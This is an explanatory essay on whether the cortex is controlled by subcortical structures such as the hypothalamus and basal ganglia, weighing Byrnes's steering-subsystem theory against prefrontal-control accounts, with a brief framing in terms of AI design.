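# Is the cortex controlled by simpler subcortical systems? The neuroscience and what it implies for AI design

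## The brain structures involved and four meanings of control

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain. It learns models of the world and forms plans, and in humans it makes up most of the brain's bulk. The smaller structures beneath it are called subcortical. Some regulate hunger and body temperature, some hold back or release movements, and some send chemical signals that change what the rest of the brain learns. Some neuroscientists think the cortex serves these structures, some think it directs them, and others think no part of the brain is in charge. AI researchers have taken up the question too, because some AI designs join a capable planner to a much simpler objective, and the brain may be a working example of that arrangement.

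The question is hard partly because "control" covers several relations, which need not all run in the same direction. The owner of a concert hall can decide whether a performance goes ahead without being able to play the music. Similarly, a small brain structure can control a large one in one respect and depend on it in another.

A brain structure's size is a poor guide to its influence. The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and other bodily states, occupies 0.3% of adult human brain volume (*A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas*). Humans have about 382,000 of the midbrain cells that supply dopamine to the movement system (*Habitual behavior and dopamine cell vulnerability in Parkinson disease*), compared with an average of some 16 billion neurons in the cortex (*The uniqueness of the human brain*). Such counts are rough; Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion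 and counting* that the familiar total of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Each of those dopamine cells makes an estimated 1 to 2.4 million connections, according to work by Bolam and Pissadaki cited in *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences*. A few hundred thousand cells can therefore influence a very large area, though a signal that spreads so widely probably carries little detail about any one movement.

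### From hunger to a reach

Suppose a person who has not eaten since morning passes a bowl of apples and takes one. All the brain structures relevant here play some part in that action.

The hypothalamus tracks the state of the body and adjusts physiology and behaviour in response. Besides hunger, it regulates thirst, temperature, sleep, sexual and parental behaviour and the response to stress. It is small but complex. In *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025) sorted 433,369 of its cells into 452 types. The neurons that matter most in the apple example are AgRP neurons, which promote eating, and POMC neurons, which suppress it. Both respond to leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. Genetic damage to this pathway causes severe obesity in humans, mice and many other vertebrates.

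The cortex recognises the apple and plans the reach. Areas towards the back of the cortex represent where the apple is relative to the eyes and hand, and areas further forward prepare the arm movement and a grip that fits the apple. The thalamus, a cluster of nuclei near the centre of the brain, relays signals from the senses to the cortex and carries signals from the basal ganglia back to it. The basal ganglia, a group of linked nuclei, keep movement circuits under inhibition and lift that inhibition selectively, so that the arm moves now and the legs stop walking. Cells in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, release dopamine into the basal ganglia, which makes movement more likely at that moment and, over repetitions, changes which connections strengthen. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and contains ready-made circuits for eye movements, posture, walking and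 chewing, so it controls much of what happens once the apple reaches the mouth.

### The loop through the basal ganglia

Almost all of the cortex sends excitatory connections to the striatum, the large input nucleus of the basal ganglia, as *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes. The striatum connects to two output nuclei, the substantia nigra pars reticulata and the internal part of the globus pallidus. These project to the thalamus, which projects back to the cortex.

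The signs of the connections matter more than the names. Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, set them out step by step. Cells in the output nuclei fire continuously, even at rest, and inhibit whatever they connect to. Cells in the striatum are mostly silent and hard to activate, and they too are inhibitory. When enough input from the cortex and thalamus arrives, a set of striatal cells fires and silences its targets in the output nuclei. Those targets stop suppressing a movement circuit further down, which is then free to act. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition: activating something by pausing the signal that holds it down. (A second, indirect pathway through the basal ganglia has the opposite effect.)

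For a long time "loop" was partly an inference, since researchers had traced the segments separately. Foster, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *The mouse cortico–basal ganglia–thalamic network*, tested whether the segments form a closed loop. They injected pairs of tracers, one that travels forward along nerve fibres and one that travels backward, into two non-adjacent stations of the loop in the same mouse. If the loop was closed, the labels should meet in the two stations that had received no injection, and they did. The team identified six loops running largely in parallel, among them one for the mouth and forelimb and one for emotional and bodily signals, each returning to the cortical cells that had fed it. It makes little sense to ask which station in a closed loop comes first, because the cortex shapes the output of the basal ganglia and that output shapes what the cortex does next.

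The loop is only part of the wiring, because the output nuclei also connect directly to the brainstem, which Frost-Nylén and colleagues think the field has often overlooked. In the mouse, the substantia nigra pars reticulata reaches 42 groups of cells there. *Neurons gating behavior* reports that two-thirds of its output goes to the brainstem's reticular formation and to the colliculi, midbrain structures that process sights and sounds. The basal ganglia can therefore affect behaviour without going back through the cortex. Many of the same output cells also send a branch to the thalamus, so the cortex receives a copy of the command before the movement happens. The brainstem sends signals up to the basal ganglia as well. In *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*, Coizet and Ambroggi (2024) suggest that these lower circuits evolved before the cortex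 expanded.

### Releasing, teaching, motivating and instructing

Four relations go by the name of control in this debate, and a different experiment would reveal each.

Releasing means permitting, blocking or energising an action that another system has prepared. A handbrake does this to a car. The driver has started the engine and chosen a direction, but the car doesn't move until the brake comes off. To show releasing, an experimenter would change only the permitting signal and find that the action starts, fails or speeds up while its form stays the same. Disinhibition by the basal ganglia is the obvious candidate. Frost-Nylén and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that in the mouse 40,000 striatal cells deal with the forelimb but only about 400 basal ganglia output cells do. Four hundred cells seem few for specifying every forelimb movement, and the researchers suggest that the output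 may simply lift inhibition from a broad area while the cortex and other structures supply the details. Releasing can be enough to produce an action when a downstream circuit already contains the details. For example, artificially activating striatal cells in the tongue region makes mice lick almost at once, most likely because the brainstem contains a complete licking circuit.

Teaching means sending signals that change what another system learns, as a piano teacher's comments change how a pupil plays the following week. To test for it, experimenters add or block the signal during practice, then remove the manipulation and check whether behaviour still differs. Dopamine is the standard example because it can strengthen the connections from cortex to striatum that were active during a successful movement. But dopamine also rises when a movement begins and makes action more likely at that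 moment, so an increase in movement when dopamine is raised does not by itself show teaching.

Motivating means making some outcomes matter more at this moment. The smell of a bakery is more tempting before lunch than after, although neither the bread nor what the passer-by knows has changed. To demonstrate this kind of control, researchers change the state of the body, for instance by withholding food, and keep skills and surroundings the same. Behaviour should shift immediately, and towards food in particular. A general increase in activity would be weaker evidence. The AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus are a likely source of motivational control.

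Instructing means specifying the content of a plan or action, including which movements to make, in what order and towards what. If a structure instructs, stimulating different points in it should produce different actions, and silencing it should remove particular actions while sparing others. There is a strong case that the cortex instructs, but there is also evidence that other structures do. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) recounts that in the lamprey, a jawless fish, stimulating different sites in the roof of the midbrain produces swimming, struggling or a bend away from a threat. Many mammals also keep a substantial part of their behaviour after losing large areas of cortex.

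One experiment is relevant to several of these relations. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) trained mice to reach for a food pellet when they heard a tone, then used light to activate inhibitory cells in the cortex, silencing one patch of it for a few seconds. When the light silenced the sensorimotor cortex opposite the reaching paw, mice began the reach in 35 of 459 trials, compared with 3,675 of 3,692 trials without the light. Silencing the patch partway through a reach froze the paw, usually within a fifth of a second. Grooming, chewing and licking continued normally.

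The missing reaches alone don't show whether the cortex contains the movement or only permits it. When the light went off, the mice immediately made a complete, normal reach, sometimes during rest periods with no tone or pellet, so the returning cortical activity was enough to trigger the whole learned sequence. This happened only in trained mice that were short of food, so whether the movement ran depended on hunger, although its content depended on the cortex. Guo and colleagues did not trace where hunger had its effect, so the result is consistent with a subcortical source of motivation but does not prove it.

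### Reward, value and goal

Three words from the study of learning cause almost as much confusion as "control". A reward is an event that the brain scores as good in itself, such as sugar on the tongue of a hungry person. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. Value is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. In the usual notation the value of a situation $s$ is

$V(s) = E[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots]$

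where $E$ means the average expected result, $r_1, r_2, r_3$ are the rewards at successive steps, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an apple worth 1 arrives on the third step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the sight of the bowl has a value of 0.81 before anyone has eaten anything.

A goal is a represented outcome that a plan aims at, such as having that apple in the hand. Unlike rewards and values, which are quantities, a goal has content, and forming one requires some model of the world.

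Reward, value and goals can occur separately. A bakery that closed last week keeps its value for a regular customer until the customer learns it has closed, even though it can no longer deliver a reward. Someone can have the goal of finishing a tax return without getting pleasure from any step of it. Reports that some subcortical structure "sets our goals" often fail to distinguish the three. Hypothalamic cells that respond to falling energy stores could supply part of a reward function without encoding anything about apples, bowls or kitchens. The cortex would still have to turn their signal into a goal.

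### The triune brain

Many readers will know a simpler answer, the "triune" brain, which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed in the second half of the twentieth century. In his model, evolution added three layers in sequence. According to *Art therapy and neuroscience*, MacLean assigned instinct and routine to the reptilian layer, which contained the basal ganglia and parts of the midbrain. He assigned maternal care, vocal communication and play to the limbic system of early mammals, which surrounded the first layer, and perception, thought and language to the neocortex and thalamus, which came last. He compared the three to "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory. On this view, control is a struggle between reason and reptilian instinct.

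Comparative anatomy does not support the history. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, point out that neurobiologists discredited the layered account long ago, although psychology textbooks still teach it. The lamprey is some of the best evidence, because its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Its basal ganglia match those of mammals in their connections, chemical transmitters and receptor types. Its small pallium, the region that gave rise to the cortex in mammals, has visual, touch and motor areas. Cisek accepts that lampreys could have evolved those areas independently, but thinks the detailed similarities point to a common ancestor that already had them. On this account, early vertebrates had almost all the basic parts of a mammalian brain.

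Some parts of the brain are still older than others. *Five Breakthroughs* describes a consensus that forerunners of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain came before the first vertebrates, and that the pallium, basal ganglia and thalamus emerged with them. This order differs from MacLean's, because the basal ganglia, which he considered reptilian, are about as old as the pallium, the forerunner of the cortex. Later changes were mostly in proportion. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is an enlarged and altered snout, not a new organ on top of one. They also reject the idea that the layers work separately. Emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as limbic structures, and the hippocampus, one of the original members of the limbic system, deals mainly with memory.

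This evolutionary history does not settle which structures control which today. A newer part can control an older one, as electronic controllers run petrol engines, or an older part can keep controlling what grew out of it. Cisek accepts much the same anatomy as Steffen and colleagues but describes the result quite differently. He regards the hypothalamus as the top-level controller of the animal's general state, and the neocortex, based on its position in the brain's basic plan, as a hugely enlarged part of one hypothalamic segment. Steffen and colleagues describe interdependent networks in which no area controls a task alone. The evolutionary record is compatible with both descriptions, so researchers have to choose between them by testing what happens when they silence, stimulate or disconnect these structures in living animals.

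## The view that the cortex serves innate drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes the most detailed case for subcortical control. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex and begins life with no useful content. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals. Of the four kinds of control, Byrnes mainly credits the steering subsystem with teaching and motivating. It can also produce some actions by itself. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run.

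Although the basal ganglia hold movements back and release them, this view places most of them on the learning side. Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), puts the whole striatum there, together with the amygdala, a region best known for its role in fear. He groups some smaller pieces, such as parts of the pallidum, with the hypothalamus and brainstem, along with the midbrain cells that release dopamine. On this account, most of the basal ganglia receive teaching signals rather than send them, so an experiment showing that the striatum controls some behaviour would not show that innate drives control it.

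### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes argues that the cortex at birth produces output that helps the animal no more often than random output would. He compares it to an artificial neural network with random connection strengths, or to an empty flash drive. His view differs from the blank slate because the genome still specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each area learns, though not what the cortex learns.

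As evidence, Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and acquires that control slowly over the first year and beyond. The size of the genome is also evidence. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix their inputs in many combinations, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the connections of each one. If the fine wiring is random, whatever receives the mixtures has to learn what they mean. Byrnes thinks many areas of the cortex work this way too, although his direct evidence for random wiring comes from fruit flies. He isn't sure how many neuroscientists would agree, since few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, has endorsed the claim for the cortex.

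The main objection is that the cortex is not empty at birth. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines of a particular orientation, even in animals whose eyelids were sewn shut before they could see anything. Byrnes's partial answer is that waves of activity in the retina before birth could give the cortex data to learn from. That may be right, but it makes the premise hard to refute, because any skill present at birth could then count as something the animal learned in the womb. Newborn behaviour is also hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, and by three months an infant has had some 4 million waking seconds to learn. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker would go further than the commenter and expect the cortex to contain innate machinery for particular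 kinds of thinking.

Byrnes needs a much weaker claim than the one he makes. The rest of the argument can proceed as long as people have to learn the concepts that figure in adult motives, such as a colleague or a debt. An inborn preference for tilted lines does not help people recognise either.

A system that can learn almost anything needs something to determine what it learns. The same learning algorithm can become strong at chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. Byrnes thinks human and squirrel cortex differ in much the same way. As a deliberately oversimplified example, he suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human brainstem rewards high social status. With its reward always set to zero, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero would make random moves forever.

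But a lot of learning needs no reward. The cortex can improve its model of the world by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors, which is roughly how language models learn from text. Curiosity may arise the same way, from the organisation of the cortex and without help from the hypothalamus. Byrnes doubts this because an animal that wanted only to reduce its prediction errors could spend all day in a dark room, and animals don't. He does accept that signals from the cortex feed into the calculation of reward, and that the line between cortical and brainstem circuitry can then be "a little bit arbitrary". The claim that reward comes from below the cortex is therefore partly a matter of labelling.

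The third premise is that genes can connect an innate reaction only to neurons whose functions are also innate. For example, a mouse runs from a bird overhead, which looks like an expanding dark shape. The mouse's visual cortex may well come to represent such shapes, but which neurons do so depends on the mouse's experience, so no gene could have connected them to the running circuit in advance. Genes can connect cells in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, because those cells have innate functions. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals process sight, taste and smell twice, once in the learning subsystem and once in the steering subsystem. The limit on what genes can connect should apply even more strongly to concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce.

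Critics can reply that genes could target a region of the cortex, if not a particular concept inside it. Sensory and motor areas of the cortex form maps, and the same commenter noted that their regular layout recurs in species separated by as much as 64 million years of evolution. An innate link from a region that usually handles faces to a social reward would be crude but possible, and evolutionary psychologists have long argued for specialised cortical modules. Such a link is harder to explain for concepts like reputation or debt, which are unlikely to have their own region of cortex.

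Byrnes concludes from these premises that fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem must supply the rewards, and that all motivation, however noble, ultimately traces back to them. A hunger striker may experience hunger as an intruding urge and the wish for freedom as their own, but on his view both grew out of innate drives. He asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the creases out of banknotes. Any answer raises another "why", until the explanation reaches something that just feels good or bad.

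That regress shows that motives have to start somewhere, but not that the starting point still controls the adult. People go on speaking French long after the teacher who taught them has died. Byrnes needs a further argument to show that the control continues.

In Byrnes's model, the cortex produces one thought after another and the steering subsystem scores each as it arrives. A thought that scores well persists and can direct movement, while a thought that scores badly vanishes and the cortex produces a different one. For example, when someone thinks of going to the gym and then of going to a café instead, the steering subsystem has scored both thoughts. This is control by releasing, applied to thoughts. However, the steering subsystem can adopt a score that the striatum has learned to estimate. Byrnes agrees that when it does, essentially all the information guiding the choice comes from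 the learned side. The steering subsystem contributes independently when it overrides the estimate, for instance because the animal is in pain or has seen a snake. How much control it exercises in an adult therefore depends on how often it overrides the estimate, which nobody has measured.

### How a fixed circuit can respond to a learned idea

Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open how circuits that contain no representation of debt or reputation could make a person care about both. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said he is "not aware of any good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires". Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, quoted the remark to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* and thinks Byrnes has an answer.

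The answer relies on predictors, which Byrnes calls thought assessors. Marblestone explains them with a spider. Something small and dark skitters towards a child, the superior colliculus detects it, and the child flinches. This much requires no knowledge of spiders. Meanwhile, a group of cells in the amygdala or striatum receives input from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch. Connections that were active just before it become stronger. In its simplest form, the learning rule would be the one engineers use to train a single artificial neuron:

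$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of one input from the cortex, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection, and the prediction $\hat{y}$ is the sum of each input's activity times its strength. The innate response $y$ is 1 if the child flinches and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose the cortical pattern for "spider" is the only active input and $\eta$ is 0.2. The prediction rises from 0 to 0.2 after one fright, to 0.36 after two and to about 0.67 after five.

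By then the word "spider" can be enough, because it activates much of the same pattern in the cortex. The predictor's output can itself set off the innate reaction, so the child's heart races with no spider in sight. The formula alone would weaken the connection each time this happened, since no real spider followed. Byrnes avoids this by proposing that the steering subsystem often treats the prediction as if it were the event.

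He thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each for a different innate signal, such as goosebumps, crying or the taste of salt. Debt could come to matter through them because the idea of debt is active before threatening letters and family quarrels, which set off innate alarm, and a predictor can learn to forecast that alarm from the idea. The hypothalamus receives only forecasts of its own reactions, not the idea itself.

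Shame needs a more complex mechanism, because it depends on what somebody else feels. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes a circuit that could produce it. Suppose Ana gets a result wrong in a talk, and a senior colleague looks straight at her and winces. Her brainstem detects the eye contact and switches on a signal that roughly means "another person". It also directs her attention to the colleague and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. Ana's cortex contains a model of feelings that normally has to match the input from her body. While that input is disconnected, the model settles on the feeling that fits the scene, which is the colleague's displeasure.

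A predictor that learned from Ana's own displeasure now responds to her colleague's. Because the "another person" signal is on, the steering subsystem can treat this response as someone else's feeling. Two further signals determine what it does next. If one marks the colleague as a friend, his displeasure counts as bad. If it marked him as an enemy, his displeasure would count as good, which is how Byrnes explains spite. The other signal, Ana's level of arousal, makes the effect larger when the stakes are high, so a boss's wince hurts her more than a neighbour's.

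This would explain why Ana dislikes her colleague's bad moods, but not why she feels ashamed of causing one. Byrnes's explanation is that people who make eye contact with Ana are usually thinking about her, so the circuit is most active when their displeasure is about her, and she learns to dread that kind of displeasure. Her predictors then trigger the same reaction in an empty office, when she only imagines the colleague rereading her slides. She can therefore feel shame there without any innate circuit that represents slides, colleagues or reputations.

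Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his account. He considers the innate detectors and the predictors solid, feels fairly good about the momentary simulation of another person's feelings, and describes the social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know which cells carry the friend-or-enemy signal but guesses they are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. The latest revision, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch".

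The evidence that an innate circuit controls laughter is easy to overstate. *A Theory of Laughter* (Byrnes, 2023) proposes that the steering subsystem triggers laughter when others are present and there is some evidence of danger but stronger evidence of safety. The rule fits tickling and peekaboo well. It also explains why people can't tickle themselves, since their own touch doesn't startle them. To apply the rule to conversation, Byrnes has to count embarrassment, confusion and broken taboos as danger. He anticipates the objection that such broad terms make the rule unfalsifiable, and concedes that it is a fair one. He also says he could not identify the cells that carry out the rule. Marblestone writes in an essay for Asterisk that researchers have found these circuits in tickled rats, which is more than Byrnes claims. Rats do make ultrasonic chirps when people tickle them, which establishes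 that they have a play signal but not what rule triggers it.

The general mechanism has better support than the social examples. Marblestone points to young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Dopamine cells in their brains signal whether a note was closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. A brain can evidently compute a reward from an internal comparison, without food or pain. However, the bird had to learn the song it is comparing against, and Byrnes is not sure anyone knows which circuit does the comparing. The result fits Byrnes's view and the view that learned content determines what the dopamine cells reward equally well.

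Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. We would expect this arrangement in a brain with many teaching signals, although flies don't have social concerns such as reputation. Marblestone also cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. The model starts with an innate cue for one object setting another in motion. It uses this cue to learn what hands look like, then uses hands and faces to learn where people are looking. It shows how a crude innate signal could lead to learning a more abstract concept. None of this work follows the whole sequence in one animal, from an innate reaction through a trained predictor to an abstract idea that triggers the reaction. Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative" and finds it hard to say what the next experiment should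 be.

### A controller that is small but not simple

If the genome specifies the steering subsystem's rules one by one, the cells there should be unusually varied. Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that they are, citing recent atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons into types by the genes each one uses. In these atlases, the greatest variety is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum. Neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, which one prominent estimate gave as many as 1,000 cell types, but the areas of the cortex largely repeat the same types in slightly different proportions. The striatum and cerebellum are also repetitive.

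Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with two power laws. If a region has $N$ neurons and $T$ types of neuron, then

$T \propto N^{a}$

where $a$ is below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. To illustrate with invented values, if $a$ were 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types. If $a$ were 1.2, it would have about 16 times as many.

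They propose that a learning region gains capacity by adding copies of a general-purpose unit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. A steering region, by contrast, has to handle special cases. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles in the head to contract in the right order, coordinated with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error could choke to death. Each such job needs its own inputs, outputs and timing, and therefore its own cells. Byrnes, like Chen and Macosko, compares the result to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles tax rules and other arbitrary requirements.

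If this is right, the steering subsystem is simpler than the cortex only in that it is much smaller and has no general model of the world. Its rules are numerous and specific, which fits the variety of cells that Tadross and colleagues found in the human hypothalamus. It also does more than send the cortex a single crude pleasure signal. Chen and Macosko describe a large set of aversions and attractions, many of them opposed, which the steering subsystem has to rank from moment to moment.

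The atlases suggest that the genome puts a great deal of specific information into these regions, as Byrnes's theory requires. If the hypothalamus had turned out as repetitive as the cortex, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. But a variety of cell types does not show that these regions control the cortex. The retina also has dozens of distinct types, and it does not set a person's goals. Swallowing would need its specialised cells even if they sent nothing to the cortex.

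Stimulation experiments are more relevant. Chen and Macosko cite studies in rodents in which activating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like loneliness. They also cite human patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. The shame case is striking because the causes of shame are usually so abstract. But the human reports are case studies, and an electrode can also excite fibres that pass nearby. These reports show that a disturbance in this part of the brain can make a person feel ashamed, but not that the hypothalamus normally determines when people feel shame.

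The paper also isn't independent support for Byrnes. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the two-subsystem idea and thank him for help during the writing. They also thank Marblestone, who cites a 2023 mouse atlas by Chen and colleagues as support for Byrnes's theory. Several research groups produced the atlases, which is a good reason to trust the pattern of cell types. But the interpretation of that pattern as a reward function comes from a small group of people who have discussed it with one another.

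### Marblestone's and Hawkins's versions

Marblestone reached a similar position before taking up Byrnes's theory. He proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised cost functions, which are rules that score how well a system is doing and thereby determine what it learns. AI developers tend to prefer one simple rule, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain has different rules for different areas of cortex and activates them at different stages of development, like a curriculum. He thinks innate signals shape skills and perception as well as desires. For example, an infant's steering subsystem directs attention to faces and voices, which helps determine what the cortex becomes good at. This account emphasises how innate signals teach the cortex more than how they motivate it, and it could be true even if adults' motives were largely independent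 of the hypothalamus.

The best-known version is probably Jeff Hawkins's. Hawkins, a computer engineer turned brain theorist, contrasts an "old brain" of drives with a "new brain" that models the world. The labels recall the triune brain and get the evolutionary history wrong in the same way. Hawkins tends to assign hunger and lust to the old brain and the wish to understand the universe to the cortex, whereas Chen and Macosko divide the brain by what each part computes and place compassion and curiosity on the steering side along with hunger. Byrnes finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains*. Hawkins holds that the cortex's model of the world has no goals or values, yet he identifies "us" with that model and hopes that we will outgrow the old brain's urges, a hope that a model without goals could not have.

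Byrnes prefers to think of the cortex and the steering subsystem as two gears in one machine, rather than as two agents competing for control. The cortex can't sustain a thought that the steering subsystem scores badly, while the steering subsystem has no plans and no understanding of the world or of itself. On his model, a person could plan surgery to alter their own hypothalamus, and the hypothalamus could score the plan highly because nothing in its rules identifies the hypothalamus as the target.

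## The views that the cortex directs, or that no part is in charge

A critic of Byrnes can accept that infants start with little besides innate rewards and still think that the adult cortex is in charge. On this view, the cortex directs behaviour, in the ordinary sense of the word, if its activity enables a goal to override a conflicting habit or urge, wherever the goal came from. The usual candidate for this role is the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead.

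### How a goal could steer the rest of the brain

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, propose that prefrontal cells hold a goal by continuing to fire in a pattern that represents the goal and the means of reaching it. This activity sends extra excitation to certain pathways elsewhere in the brain. Pathways compete, and the one with the most excitation determines what the person does, so a modest increase can change the person's action.

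Their main example is the Stroop task. Someone sees the word GREEN printed in red ink and has to name the ink's colour. Adults have had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours, so "green" comes to mind first. People can still name the ink's colour, but they are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink agree. Patients with frontal damage have more trouble, especially when the instructions keep changing.

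In 1990 Cohen and two colleagues built a computer model of the task. It has one pathway for the word and one for the ink, and both lead to units for the possible answers. Two further units, which stand for prefrontal cells, represent "attend to the word" and "attend to the colour". To see how they work, suppose that each unit in the middle of a pathway has an activity of

$a = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$

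where $x$ is the sum of its inputs and sits at −4 when nothing is happening, so that the unit is almost silent. The word adds 3 to $x$ for the matching answer and subtracts 3 for the other. The ink has the weaker pathway, so it adds or subtracts only 2. (These numbers are invented.) Adding up the two pathways, "green" gets 0.27 and "red" gets 0.12, and the model reads the word. An instruction to name the ink switches on the colour unit, which adds 4 to everything in the colour pathway. "Red" now gets 0.88 and "green" gets 0.39.

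The colour unit pushes both answers equally. It increases the ink's influence on the answer but contains no information about which ink is on the card. Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who decides which track a train takes but doesn't drive it. Of the four kinds of control, this is instructing, but the prefrontal cortex specifies only a rule. Other parts of the brain, some of them subcortical, turn that rule into an action.

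The theory also implies that prefrontal control is often temporary. A visitor to England who is used to traffic coming from the left has to keep "I am in England" in mind to look right before crossing. If the prefrontal activity that maintains this thought fades, the visitor looks left again. After enough crossings, the pathway for looking right becomes strong enough to work without help, and the prefrontal cortex is free for other tasks.

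Recordings from monkeys fit the idea that prefrontal cells represent rules. Asaad and colleagues taught monkeys that one picture meant "look left" and another "look right", then swapped the meanings. The largest group of cells, 44%, responded to a particular pairing of picture and direction, and few responded to the picture or the movement alone.

Such recordings don't show that the cells influence anything, but an experiment by Tomita and colleagues does. They cut the fibres that let the visual areas of a monkey's two hemispheres exchange information, but left the fibres between the two prefrontal areas intact. Then they showed a cue to one hemisphere. After a delay, visual cells in the other hemisphere, which could not have received the cue from the eyes, represented the picture that the monkey had learned to associate with the cue. This activity disappeared when the researchers cut the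 prefrontal fibres too. The prefrontal cortex had evidently supplied the content of a memory to another area. However, that area was also cortical, so the result is little evidence of whether the cortex directs the hypothalamus or the dopamine cells.

### Prefrontal connections and prefrontal damage

The prefrontal cortex does have access to those structures. Its upper outer part connects densely with the basal ganglia and also connects with the superior colliculus. The parts above the eyes and along the midline connect with the amygdala and hypothalamus, either directly or through the thalamus. Prefrontal projections also influence midbrain dopamine cells. So every subcortical structure that supposedly controls the cortex also receives signals from it. Someone who believes that the cortex directs could therefore argue that even the brain's reward signals depend on what the cortex understands.

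Connections alone can't show that one part of the brain directs the others. Most connections run in both directions, and a region can send signals to another without controlling it. Damage to the region thought to be in charge is more informative, because it shows what the rest of the brain does without it.

People with prefrontal damage can usually still perform the components of an action but have trouble putting them together. Miller and Cohen mention a patient who stirred the coffee before adding the cream. In a card-sorting test where the rule occasionally changes, for instance from colour to shape, such patients learn the first rule without much difficulty but can't adapt to the next one. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who picked up and used objects within their reach without being asked. The theory explains this well, since the sight of a familiar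 object activates a well-practised way of using it and no goal supports a different action.

The behaviour that takes over in these patients is mostly habit. Using a comb or sorting by colour is learned, not an innate drive released from restraint. Damage to the area above the eyes fits the popular picture of reason holding back desire more closely, because it mainly affects tasks that involve food, emotion or other people. Miller and Cohen doubt that this area specialises in inhibition. They suggest that such things provoke strong automatic reactions, so a goal needs more support to override them.

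Neither kind of damage reveals where goals come from, and Miller and Cohen's answer is partly subcortical. They propose that when an action succeeds, signals from the brainstem strengthen the prefrontal pattern that led to it. Dopamine may also determine when one goal replaces another. For example, when someone walking to work notices a $20 bill, the unexpected prospect of reward produces a burst of dopamine, which lets "pick up the bill" replace "get to work". Miller and Cohen want a mechanism like this so that they don't have to imagine a little person inside the prefrontal cortex who chooses its goals. In their account, then, the prefrontal cortex directs behavior but relies on the midbrain for teaching and for a form of releasing. They leave open whether the mechanism could replace a subgoal, such as the next chess move, while preserving the strategy behind it.

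### A learning system that trains another

The midbrain could teach the cortex how to learn. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in simulations at DeepMind. It treated the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus as one recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself and can carry information forward in time. A simple reward-learning rule, standing in for dopamine, slowly adjusted the network's connections over many related tasks. The researchers then froze the connections and gave the network new tasks.

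In one task, the frozen network chose between two options, each with its own unknown chance of giving a reward. It tried both and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the purpose. Since its connections could no longer change, it must have been learning through its activity, which tracked recent choices and rewards. It found the better option faster when it had been trained on pairs whose chances always added up to 1, so that an unrewarded choice of one option was evidence in favor of the other.

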